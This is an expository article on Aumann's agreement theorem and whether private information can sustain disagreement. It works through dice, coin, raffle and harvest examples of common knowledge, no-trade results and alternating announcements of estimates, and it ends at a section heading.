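# Agreement theorems and whether private information can sustain persistent disagreement

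## Priors, private information and common knowledge

Agreement theorems are results in probability theory and game theory about when people who reason correctly can hold different estimates of the same thing. Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, proved the first in 1976: if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates are fully in the open between them, those estimates must be equal. The result surprised people because it seems to rule out the most ordinary explanation of disagreement, that each person has evidence the other lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) notes that people often knowingly hold different opinions, and that it is natural to attribute the difference to private information. Whether that explanation works depends on a few terms that have stricter meanings here than in everyday speech.

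### Updating on evidence

A prior is the probability a person gives to an event before taking some evidence into account. A posterior, also called an estimate, is the probability after updating on that evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

The rule is easiest to work in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then comes down to one multiplication:

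posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a union has called a rail strike for Friday, and Ann and Ben both start at 20% that it will go ahead. Ann walks past the union's office and sees members loading placards into a van. She puts the chance of seeing this at 60% if the strike is going ahead and 10% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a probability of 60%. Ben has a cousin in the rail company's management, who tells him that talks have resumed. He puts the chance of this news at 30% if the strike is going ahead and 60% if it is not, so his likelihood ratio is 1/2. His odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8, which is a probability of about 11%.

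Neither has made a mistake. The whole gap between 60% and 11% comes from private information, which is evidence that one party has and the other lacks. Their pooled information is everything that either of them knows. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the strike goes ahead, the pooled odds are the prior odds multiplied by both ratios, which gives 1/4 × 6 × 1/2 = 3/4, or a probability of about 43%.

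If the cousin spoke in confidence, Ben is not free to share his evidence, but he can still report the estimate he bases on it. If Ann knows that Ben started from 20%, she can divide his new odds by his old ones to recover his likelihood ratio of 1/2 without hearing about the cousin. She can then update on it as if she had the evidence herself. To do this, she must know his prior, trust his arithmetic and honesty, and be sure that his evidence does not overlap with hers. Where those conditions hold, Ann can learn how strong Ben's evidence is even though it stays secret, so private information seems a less secure explanation of disagreement.

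### States of the world and information partitions

The strike example leaves out what each person knows about the other's position. Game theorists represent this knowledge with a model that *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes. A state of the world specifies everything that anyone in the situation might be uncertain about. A person's information partition divides all possible states into cells, each made up of states the person cannot tell apart. The person knows which cell contains the true state, but not which state in the cell it is.

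Suppose a fair die is rolled, so that there are six states, and Ann and Ben both give each state a prior of 1/6. Neither sees the roll. Ann is told only whether the number is odd or even, and Ben only whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Ann's partition has the cells {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, and Ben's has {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. In this model, a person knows something when it is true in every state of the cell they are in. If the roll is a 5, Ann knows that it is odd but not that it is high, and Ben knows that it is high but not that it is odd.

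To find the probability that the number is prime (2, 3 or 5), each counts the primes in their own cell and divides by three.

| Roll | Ann's cell | Ben's cell | Ann's estimate | Ben's estimate | Estimate from pooled information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | low | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | even | low | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | odd | low | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | even | high | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | odd | high | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
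| 6 | even | high | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

On a roll of 5, their estimates are 2/3 and 1/3, and they differ only because each has different private information. If they pool it, they know the roll is 5, the only number that is both odd and high. The pooled probability is therefore 1, which is higher than both estimates, whereas in the strike example it fell between them.

The model assumes that Ann knows Ben's partition, though not which cell he is in. People are often unsure what others could have learned, but Aumann argues that the assumption follows from what a state is. If Ann is unsure whether Ben heard "low or high", then a number from one to six is an incomplete description of the world, and each state should be split in two. The die would then have twelve states, each pairing a number with "Ben heard" or "Ben did not hear", and Ann's partition would leave open whether Ben heard. *Information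 and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022), a set of lecture notes, works through a small case of this kind.

The last concept needed is the meet of two partitions, which is the finest partition that both of them refine. One partition refines another if every cell of the first lies inside some cell of the second. Liang finds the meet by picturing an ant that starts on the true state and can walk to any other state in the same cell of either person's partition, as many times as it likes. The states it can reach form one cell of the meet. If the ant starts on 5, it can reach 1 and 3 through Ann's cell, 4 and 6 through Ben's cell, and then 2 from 1 or 3 through Ben's other cell. The meet therefore has a single cell, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}.

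Each of the ant's steps stands for one person's uncertainty about the other. Ann has learned that the number is odd, so she has ruled out 2. But as far as she knows, the number could be 3, and then Ben would have learned that it is low and would consider 2 possible. A state is in the same cell of the meet as the true state when a chain such as "Ann thinks it possible that Ben thinks it possible that..." leads to it.

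### Both know it, and common knowledge

On a roll of 5, Ann and Ben both know that the number is not 2, Ann because she knows it is odd and Ben because he knows it is high. But Ann does not know that Ben knows this. The fact is mutual knowledge, which means that each of them knows it, whether or not either knows that the other does. Common knowledge is much stronger. It requires that both know the fact, that both know that both know it, and so on without end.

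Mutual knowledge usually becomes common knowledge through a public announcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes students who arrive for a class, each having heard privately that the instructor, Peter, will be late. Each may suppose that nobody else has heard. Then one student says aloud that Peter has told her he will be late. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but now everyone knows that everyone knows, and everyone knows that too. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025), the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker suggests "It's out there" as the closest everyday phrase for common knowledge. Pinker also uses the concept to explain veiled bribes and propositions. Any adult understands what they mean, but because nobody has spoken plainly, each side can still wonder whether the other knows that they understood.

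Telling people something they all already know can change what they are able to work out. A puzzle about a barbecue, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how. Two of the diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. The diners can see each other's faces but not their own, so everyone knows that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this and says that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both messy diners reach for a napkin at the second. Each has reasoned that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces, concluded from the announcement that the sauce was on their own face, and wiped it off at the first ring. Without the announcement, neither could reason this way, because if one of them were clean, the other would see no sauce and would not know that anyone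 was messy.

A fact is common knowledge at a given state exactly when it is true throughout the cell of the meet that contains that state. In the die example, that cell contains all six numbers, so the only common knowledge Ann and Ben have about the roll is that it is a number from one to six. Each already knows that the roll isn't a two, but if a third person announces this to them both, it becomes common knowledge and 2 drops out of the model for both. Nobody has to think through infinitely many levels for this to happen. It is enough for there to be an event that everyone present knows about whenever it occurs. Philosophers still debate whether such an event, in the strict sense, ever occurs in real life. The essay *Contra Common Knowledge* argues that it never does.

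The difference matters for the question about the two colleagues, because people can also have mutual or common knowledge of estimates. Liang gives an example with a four-sided die. Ann learns whether the roll is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}, and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Both estimate the probability that the roll is 1 or 4. Suppose the die lands on 2. Ann knows that the roll is 1 or 2, so her estimate is 1/2. Ben knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3.

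Moreover, each knows the other's estimate. Ann knows that the roll is 1 or 2, and in either case Ben has learned "not a 4" and must be at 1/3. Ben knows that Ann is at 1/2, because each of her cells contains exactly one of the two winning numbers. So they disagree even though they share a prior, have reasoned correctly and know each other's estimates. But Ben does not know that Ann knows his estimate. As far as he knows, the roll could be 3, in which case Ann would be unable to exclude a 4, and on a 4 Ben would be certain of a win. Private information can therefore sustain disagreement between two people even when each knows the other's estimate, provided that the estimates are not common knowledge. Aumann's theorem covers the case in which they are.

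### The common prior assumption

Every example so far has assumed that Ann and Ben began with the same probabilities. This is called the common prior assumption. Two people have a common prior if they would give the same probabilities to everything, given the same information. Their estimates can still differ if their information differs, as when Ann was at 60% and Ben at 11%.

Economists also call the common prior assumption the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considered situations such as two sellers who compete on price without knowing each other's costs. What the first seller should charge depends on what she believes about her rival's costs, on what she believes he believes about hers, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this infinite regress by treating the situation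 as the outcome of a lottery, which draws each seller's costs, and each seller's information about the other, from one "basic probability distribution" that both of them know. Each seller sees only part of the draw and forms probabilities by updating the basic distribution on that part.

Harsanyi interpreted this distribution as the beliefs of a "properly informed observer", someone who has all the information that the players share and none that is private to any of them. A common prior is then the opinion that either Ann or Ben would hold given only their shared information. This interpretation is useful because it doesn't require that they ever actually held identical opinions.

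The doctrine rests on the idea that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. In Aumann's formulation, people who have always had precisely the same information have no rational basis for arriving at different probabilities. Harsanyi himself, however, recommended in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* that a common distribution be assumed unless there were special reasons against it, and he extended his theory to cases without one. How far the doctrine holds for real people remains in dispute.

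### Four explanations of a lasting disagreement

Suppose two people have told each other their estimates and still disagree. One possible explanation is private information, where each is reasoning correctly from a common prior but they have different evidence. Another is that their estimates are not common knowledge, which can happen even when each knows the other's estimate, as Ann and Ben did with the four-sided die.

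They may also have different priors. If Ben had thought from the start that the die was loaded towards high numbers, he and Ann might still disagree after sharing everything they had heard about the roll.

The remaining explanation is that someone reasons badly or reports dishonestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the milder form, in which people who are not sure that others update by Bayes' rule can attribute a disagreement to someone else's bad updating. Ben may misjudge how strong his cousin's news is as evidence, or give too little weight to what Ann's 60% implies about her evidence. Or he may reason correctly but tell Ann a different probability from the one he reached.

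## Aumann's theorem and two people tossing one coin

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) states and proves the theorem in four pages. Aumann published it "with some diffidence" because the result is mathematically trivial once the definitions are in place.

### The statement and the proof

Suppose Ann and Ben share a prior p, and each has an information partition in which every cell has positive probability. For any event A and any true state, if it is common knowledge at that state that Ann's estimate of A's probability is a and Ben's is b, then a = b, however different their evidence.

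The six-sided die shows why. Ann learns whether the roll is odd or even, and Ben learns whether it is low or high. No set of winning numbers can make Ann's estimate of the chance of a win always 2/3 and Ben's always 1/3. Ann's estimate is always 2/3 only if two of the three odd numbers and two of the three even numbers win, which makes four winning numbers. Ben's is always 1/3 only if one low number and one high number win, which makes two.

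Aumann's proof is the same count in general form.

1. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout M, so Ann's estimate is a at every state in M, and Ben's is b at every state in M.
2. M consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, with no overlap and nothing left over. Call them C₁, C₂ and so on. Ann's estimate in each cell is the share of the cell's probability that falls in A, so p(A and Cᵢ) / p(Cᵢ) = a for every one of them.
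3. Multiplying out gives p(A and Cᵢ) = a × p(Cᵢ).
4. Adding these equations over all of Ann's cells in M gives p(A and M) = a × p(M). So a is the probability of A given M.
5. Ben's cells also fill M exactly, and the same steps with his cells show that b is the probability of A given M. Hence a = b.

The probability of A given M is the average of Ann's estimates across her cells, weighted by each cell's probability. If all those estimates are the same number, the average is that number too. Ben's partition divides M differently, but the weighted average of his estimates is also the probability of A given M.

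The proof also shows that the probability they agree on is the one an outsider would give if they started from the same prior and knew only what is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. Ann may still know a great deal that Ben does not, but her estimate is the same as the outsider's. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Leifer and Duarte, 2022) includes this value in its statement of the theorem, which covers any number of people.

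The common prior matters in step 5, where Ann's and Ben's calculations use the same p. If Ben had a different prior, b would be his own probability of A given M, which need not equal hers. Common knowledge matters in step 1, but the theorem does not require the estimates to be known exactly. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) covers cases where only a range for each estimate is common knowledge, and also shows that large disagreements remain impossible under somewhat weaker forms of common knowledge.

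In 2026 the economist Scott Kominers and a group from the company Axiom Math wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, reported that the system had flagged an assumption that Aumann stated but did not prove. The headline overstates this, since the five steps above are a complete proof from Aumann's premises. A reader raised the Lean work in a comment on *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a blog post by the computer scientist Aaronson, who answered that the need for a common prior had been understood for half a century. The reader replied that the Lean version isolates a weaker assumption. Ann and Ben need not share a prior about everything, as long as they give A the same probability given M.

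### One toss each

Aumann's example uses a coin of unknown bias. Ann and Ben have a uniform prior on the bias, meaning that they consider every long-run frequency of heads, from never to always, equally likely. With this prior, someone who has seen h heads in n tosses assigns probability (h + 1) / (n + 2) to heads on the next toss, which is 1/2 before any tosses.

Each of them tosses the coin once in private. Ann gets heads, so she estimates the probability that the next toss will be heads at 2/3. Ben gets tails, so his estimate is 1/3. They then tell each other their estimates. Ann reasons that Ben would have said 2/3 if he had tossed heads, so he must have tossed tails. Between them they have seen one head in two tosses, so she revises her estimate to 2/4, or 1/2. Ben reasons the same way and also revises his to 1/2.

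As with the cousin's news about the strike, Ann has the full benefit of Ben's evidence without having seen it.

| Ann's toss | Ben's toss | Prior probability | Ann's first estimate | Ben's first estimate | Estimate from pooled information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| heads | tails | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| tails | heads | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| tails | tails | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

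The two tosses match more often than not because the coin may well be biased, and a bias favors the same side on both tosses. Before anyone speaks, the cell of the meet contains all four rows. Ann's and Ben's estimates are each 2/3 in some rows and 1/3 in others, so neither is common knowledge and the theorem allows them to differ. After both have spoken, the cell contains only the second row.

Aumann remarks that if two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, the posteriors are common knowledge. Ann and Ben's announcements of 2/3 and 1/3 don't contradict the theorem, because those numbers are common knowledge only as the estimates they held before speaking. Each gains information by listening, and the theorem applies to the estimates they hold after taking all of it into account.

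### Four tosses each, and nobody knows how many

Ann could infer Ben's toss from his estimate because she knew that he had tossed once. Aumann then supposes that each person may toss several times and that neither knows how many times the other has tossed. Ann and Ben each toss four times, and Ann gets HHHT while Ben gets HTTT. The formula gives Ann an estimate of 4/6 and Ben an estimate of 2/6, the same 2/3 and 1/3 as before.

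When Ben says 1/3, Ann cannot tell whether he has seen a single tail, one head in four tosses or two heads in seven. The difference matters to her:

- If he saw a single tail, they have three heads in five tosses between them, and her estimate should be 4/7, or about 57%.
- If he saw one head in four, they have four heads in eight, and it should be 1/2.
- If he saw two heads in seven, they have five heads in eleven, and it should be 6/13, or about 46%.

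Her new estimate therefore depends on how probable she considers each number of tosses. Aumann writes that some revision is certainly in order, but that it is not clear that the revised estimates will be equal.

A numerical example shows that they need not be. Suppose each person had an even chance of getting one toss or four, independently of the other, and both know this. Given her own HHHT, Ann gives a single toss by Ben a 1/3 chance of landing tails, and four tosses an 8/63 chance of including exactly one head. When she learns that his estimate is 1/3, she therefore thinks it about 72% likely that he tossed only once. Averaging over the two possibilities, she moves from 67% to 16/29, or about 55%. Ben's position mirrors hers, so he moves from 33% to about 45%.

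So they still disagree after one exchange, although they share a prior and have made no mistake. Each thinks the other probably has only one toss, and therefore gives more weight to their own evidence. This is reasonable for both, even though their evidence is equally strong.

In a second exchange, Ben says 45%. If he had tossed only once, he would have given Ann's 2/3 more weight and moved to about 52%, so Ann can tell that he tossed four times. Ben can likewise work out how many times Ann tossed, and both move to 1/2. Aumann concludes that, in general, such an exchange continues until the estimates are equal.

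### Where the chain of knowledge breaks

The earlier die example, in which Ann and Ben knew each other's estimates and still disagreed, is based on one in Aumann's paper. Ann was told only that the four-sided die had landed on a 1 or a 2, so she put the chance of a 1 or a 4 at 1/2. Ben was told only that the roll was not a 4, so he put the chance at 1/3.

The break appears when one lists the rolls on which each statement about Ben's estimate is true.

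| Statement | Rolls on which it is true |
|---|---|
| Ben's estimate is 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ann knows that Ben's estimate is 1/3 | 1, 2 |
| Ben knows that Ann knows that his estimate is 1/3 | none |

The second row omits 3 because Ann cannot rule out a 4 when the roll is 3. Ben can never tell a 1 or a 2 from a 3, so the last row is empty. Ann's estimate, by contrast, is 1/2 on every roll, so it is common knowledge from the start.

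The proof therefore works for Ann but not for Ben. The cell M contains all four rolls, two of which win, so the probability of a win given M is 1/2, which is Ann's estimate. Ben's estimate also averages 1/2 over M, because it is 1/3 on three of the rolls and 1 on the fourth. But because it varies within M, his estimate on a given roll can differ from that average.

If Ben now says "one third" aloud, Ann learns nothing new, but it becomes common knowledge that the roll was not a 4. Ann would then be at 0 if the roll were a 3, so when she repeats that she is at 1/2, Ben can rule out the 3 as well and move to 1/2. They had disagreed even though each knew the other's estimate, and telling each other their estimates ended the disagreement.

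### Aumann's own caution

In the same paper, Aumann observes that some people respect each other's opinions and still "disagree heartily about subjective probabilities". One could take this as evidence against the Harsanyi doctrine. If the theorem is valid but its conclusion doesn't hold for real people, then at least one of its premises doesn't either, and the common prior is an obvious candidate.

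Aumann thought this evidence inconclusive, because even people who respect each other's acumen may suspect each other of errors in arriving at their posteriors. He meant systematic biases like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described two years earlier, rather than slips in arithmetic. Tversky had also suggested to him in conversation that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think.

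In the coin example, suspicion of bias is enough to prevent agreement. Suppose Ann believes that Ben dislikes heads and would report 1/3 whatever he tossed. She then learns nothing from his report and stays at 2/3. If Ben suspects that Ann would report 2/3 whatever she tossed, he stays at 1/3. They can therefore keep disagreeing even if neither is biased. An observer who saw only the two estimates could not tell whether mutual suspicion or a difference in priors caused the disagreement.

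Aumann also used the theorem to make sense of methods for reconciling experts' probabilities, such as the Delphi technique, in which panel members give estimates, see a summary of the others' and revise their own over several rounds. He thought reconciling probabilities makes sense if the panel members are implicitly exchanging information, but he saw no such justification if their probabilities differ because of "innate" priors.

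### Why private information alone cannot support a bet

Two people with different estimates can usually find a bet that both of them like. Before Ann and Ben say anything about their single tosses, she puts the probability of heads at 2/3 and he puts it at 1/3. If Ann bets Ben a dollar on heads at even stakes, each expects to win 33 cents on average. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, describe the range of stakes at which both sides expect a profit. Here, both do whenever Ben risks more than half and less than twice what Ann does.

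The bet stops being attractive when each asks why the other is willing to take it. Ben would want to bet against heads at even stakes only if he had tossed tails. Ann can therefore infer his toss from his acceptance, just as she could from his estimate, and she revises her own estimate to 1/2. Ben does the same, so neither expects to gain. Changing the stakes does not make the bet acceptable to both. If Ben had to put up $1.50 against Ann's dollar, Ann would still like the bet after working out his toss, but Ben would have worked out hers and would refuse. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) proved more generally in *Don't Bet on It* that if two people share a prior and their information partitions are common knowledge, merely discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

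Aumann's averaging argument gives a short proof that if two people share a prior and care only about their expected winnings, it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet with each other. Suppose it were. Ann would then expect a profit in every one of her cells within M, and so on average over M, and the same would be true of Ben. But Ann wins whatever Ben loses, so with a shared prior the two averages must add up to zero and cannot both be positive.

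Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the argument from bets to trade in general. Their opening example is a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. The theorem has three conditions:

- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- Before the private reports arrive, the traders have already made every exchange that could benefit some of them without harming others. Economists call such a position Pareto-optimal.
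- The traders agree on how probable each report would be if the harvest were going to be good, and if it were going to be poor.

If it is then common knowledge that a proposed trade is possible and that everyone is willing to make it, everyone must be indifferent between trading and not trading. If they are all strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place.

The last condition is weaker than a common prior. The traders may start with different probabilities of a good harvest, as long as they agree on the likelihood ratio of every report. Different priors could have led them to bet before the reports came in, but by assumption they have already made every such bet worth making. Their only remaining motive to trade is the hope of profiting from private information, and another trader's willingness to take the other side is a reason to doubt that they would profit. Milgrom and Stokey mention in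 a footnote that their colleague Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Their numerical example shows how much reasoning it can take to rule out a bet. If we recast it as a bet on a harvest, a survey gives a reading from 1 to 5. Ann learns only whether the reading is 1–2, 3–4 or 5, and Ben learns only whether it is 1, 2–3 or 4–5. Ann considers betting a dollar on a good harvest against Ben's dollar on a poor one.

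| Reading | Prior probability of this reading and a good harvest | Prior probability of this reading and a poor harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Suppose the reading is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, so she assigns a good harvest a probability of 2/3. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, so he assigns a poor harvest a probability of 2/3. If each considers only their own information, both accept.

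Ann might also ask what she can learn from Ben's acceptance. On a 3 he would put the probability of a poor harvest at 2/3, and on a 4 at 5/9. He would accept in either case, so she learns nothing and still wants the bet. Ben can reason the same way about her. At this stage each knows that the other would accept, and both still want the bet.

It fails when they follow the reasoning through. On a reading of 1, Ben would know that a good harvest was 80% likely, and he would refuse. So if Ann had learned "1–2" and Ben accepted, the reading would have to be 2, where a good harvest has a probability of only 1/4. Ann would therefore refuse whenever she learned "1–2". Ben would likewise refuse whenever he learned "4–5", because Ann would refuse on a 5, and on a 4 a poor harvest has a probability of only 1/4. Ann, who has learned "3–4", can therefore win or lose money only if the reading is 3, where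 the two harvests are equally likely. Ben reaches the same conclusion, and if they are even slightly averse to risk, both decline.

Real traders behave very differently. *Can Rational People Truly Disagree?*, White and Haghani's (2025) interview with Aumann, covers why enormous trading volumes puzzle economists. *Learning and belief based trade* explains that the no-trade theorems conflict with the natural account of speculation, which is that people trade on what they know. Assuming that traders are indifferent to risk does not remove the conflict, since David Kreps and Jean Tirole proved similar results for that case.

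Some trading has nothing to do with private information. A farmer who sells grain futures to lock in a price may accept slightly unfavourable terms for that insurance. The theorem allows such trades because the farmer's position before the sale was not Pareto-optimal. Trade between two speculators is harder to explain as insurance. They may disagree about what the reports mean, or they may fail to ask why the other side is willing to trade. Trading volume alone does not show which of these is the cause, so it is evidence against the theorem's conditions as a whole rather than against common priors in particular.

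The theory also has an internal problem. Milgrom and Stokey showed that price changes can reflect traders' private reports so fully that a trader who sees the prices has no further use for their own report. They then asked how the information gets into prices if informed traders do not trade, and answered that explaining this requires a model of how prices form. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their assumptions leave such a model nothing to explain, because those assumptions already let every trader calculate the equilibrium price.

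Economists have nevertheless been slow to give up the common prior. Libgober (2026), in *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn*, accepts that people seem to agree to disagree everywhere, but cites the economist Stephen Morris for one of the strongest reasons to keep the assumption: without it, a theorist needs some other limit on how far beliefs may differ for a model to yield sharp predictions.

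## Two people announcing their estimates in turn

Aumann's theorem applies once two people's estimates are common knowledge. Aumann also wrote that people who keep telling each other their estimates will in general end up agreeing, but gave no general proof. Two students, John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis, proved it after coming across his paper in the summer of 1977. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they recall that neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

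Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, considered two people who share a prior and whose information partitions have finitely many cells. Ann states her estimate, Ben updates on it and states his, Ann updates on that and states a new one, and so on. Neither mentions any evidence. They proved that after finitely many announcements the two estimates are equal and stay equal.

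### Why the exchange has to end

When Ann announces her estimate, both people can rule out every state in which she would have announced a different one. The remaining states are those consistent with every estimate announced so far.

Suppose that at some point after the first announcement, Ann gives a number that crosses out no states. She would then have given that number in every remaining state, so her estimate is common knowledge. Ben's is too, because his last announcement crossed out every state in which he would have given another number, and no states have been crossed out since. By Aumann's theorem, the two estimates are equal. *Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis 2016) gives a short version of this argument.

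So each announcement after the first either shows that the two already agree or rules out at least one whole cell of the speaker's partition, or whatever is left of that cell. If Ann's partition has n₁ cells and Ben's has n₂, at most (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) cells can be ruled out, because the cell each person is actually in never can be. Allowing for a first announcement that rules out nothing, they agree in fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps, which is the bound that Liang gives. The bound depends on how many different things each person could have learned, not on the number of states. The person with fewer cells also limits the length of the conversation, since each of their turns after the first must rule out one of their cells until the two agree. If Ann could have learned only one of two things, the conversation is short however much Ben might know.

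The bound holds only for finite partitions. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2021) gives an example in which two rational people need infinitely many stages, because each message can carry very little information. The bound also counts only announcements, not the work of calculating what each one implies.

### Nine states

Liang works through an example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Ann and Ben estimate the probability that the state is 3 or 4. Ann's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}, and Ben's is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}. The true state is 1, so Ann knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and Ben knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If Ann speaks first, the conversation goes as follows.

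| Announcement | States it rules out | What the speaker would have said there | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | none | | 1 to 3 |

Ann and Ben learn nothing new about the state from the first two announcements. Ann already knew that Ben's estimate was 1/2. Ben knew that Ann had narrowed the state to either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and her estimate would be 1/3 in either case.

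Ben learns something only when Ann repeats her estimate. If the state had been 4, Ann would have started with {4, 5, 6} and also said 1/3. After hearing Ben say 1/2, she would have ruled out 5 and 6 and changed her estimate to 1. Because she says 1/3 again, Ben rules out 4 and changes his to 1/3.

Here n₁ + n₂ is 6, and Ann and Ben agree after three announcements. They reach the same estimate as they would have by pooling their information, since together they know only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. Ann is right never to change her estimate, because Ben has no evidence that she lacks, but to an onlooker it would look as if she just repeated it until he gave in.

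### Repeating the same two numbers

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any given number of rounds before agreeing. Their 2023 paper contains an example in which the announcements run 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. Scaled up to whole numbers, the example can be described as a box of 3,280 raffle tickets. Each ticket has a color and a letter, and either wins or loses. Someone draws a ticket at random and tells Ann only its color and Ben only its letter.

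| Color | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 27 win, 9 lose | | | | |
| Orange | | 27 win | 9 lose | | |
| Yellow | 72 lose | 216 win | | | |
| Green | | | 3 win | | 1 lose |
| Blue | | 729 lose | | 2,187 win | |

Suppose the ticket is a red A.

1. Ann says 3/4. Three quarters of the tickets of every color win, so this rules out nothing.
2. Ben says 1/4. With a D he would have been sure of a win, and with an E sure of a loss, so both letters are out.
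3. Ann says 3/4 again. Without D and E, every green ticket left wins and every blue one loses. She would have been certain with either color, so both are out.
4. Ben says 1/4 again. Every B left now wins and every C left loses, so those letters are out.
5. Ann says 3/4 a third time. The only yellow tickets left are losing As, and no orange tickets are left at all, so the ticket must be red.
6. Ben now knows that it is a red A. Of those 36 tickets, 27 win, so he says 3/4.

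The two people learn from each other during the five announcements, even though they sound as if they aren't listening. From every repetition after the first, the listener learns that the speaker is still not certain, and this eventually resolves their disagreement. Adding more colors and letters to the example would make the repetition last longer.

A stalled conversation therefore doesn't prove that two people have different priors or that one of them is being stubborn, though it can be evidence of either. After Ann says 3/4, an eavesdropper who shared their prior would also put the chance of a win at 3/4. Ben's possible replies, weighted by how likely each is, must average 3/4. Since no reply can be higher than 1, he can answer 1/4 at most a third of the time. The same limit applies when Ann answers his 1/4 with 3/4. The conversation above contains four such reversals, so its probability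 is at most (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. Its actual probability is about 1 in 91, since 36 of the 3,280 tickets produce it. Ten reversals between 3/4 and 1/4 would have a probability below 1 in 59,000.

The limit is much looser when the gap is narrow. For ten reversals between 55% and 50%, it is about 37%. A long stall between two people five points apart is therefore little evidence of whether they are rational. If they were fifty points apart, shared a prior and were updating correctly, a long stall would be a remarkable coincidence. Coincidence is no longer a serious explanation if many pairs stall with a gap that wide.

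One can also ask the two people what they learned from each other's repeated estimates. In the raffle, Ben could say after step 3 that Ann's ticket is not green or blue, and explain why. If neither person can name anything that the other's last answer ruled out, and both know this, then their estimates are effectively common knowledge and private information no longer explains their disagreement.

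### What a transcript can show

Polemarchakis proved in 2016 that any finite sequence of estimates can come from two people who share a prior and update correctly, provided that no estimate is 0 or 1 and the last two are equal. Ann and Ben could both say 1/4 several times, apparently in full agreement, and then both move to 3/4. One of them could also be an expert who never changes their estimate, while the other's changes arbitrarily before settling on the expert's.

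The raffle illustrates how the 2023 paper builds such conversations backwards. The construction starts with the red A tickets, on which Ann and Ben would agree at once. Adding 72 losing tickets with the letter A makes Ben announce 1/4 before they agree. Adding tickets with new letters makes Ann announce 3/4 before Ben speaks. With those tickets included, she would give the same number for every color, so her announcement reveals nothing. Each earlier announcement needs another layer of tickets that might have been drawn but weren't.

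The one exception is certainty, meaning an estimate of 0 or 1. If Ann announces either, Ben must agree at once, because a person with a correct prior and correct reasoning is never certain of something false. Short of certainty, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis note that someone could be 99.9999% sure of one thing and, at their next turn, 99.9999% sure of the opposite.

These results apply to an observer who sees only the announced estimates. Such an observer can always invent a box of tickets that fits a finite transcript, although that box may make the conversation extremely improbable. An observer who also knew what Ann and Ben could have learned could check each step, as in the raffle.

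Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, studied when an infinitely long transcript is consistent with a common prior. Two people with a common prior are in a sense one person with two sets of information. If one picks out sometimes Ann's estimate and sometimes Ben's as the conversation goes on, the result should therefore look like the estimates of a single person who is learning more and more, and such estimates settle down. They proved that, setting aside conversations with probability zero, a pair of endless sequences is consistent with a common prior exactly when every sequence picked out this way could have come from a single learner. If Ann said 3/4 and Ben said 1/4 for ever, alternating between their estimates would give a sequence that never settles, so they could not share a prior. But any finite part of that transcript would be consistent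 with a common prior.

### Agreeing without using the evidence

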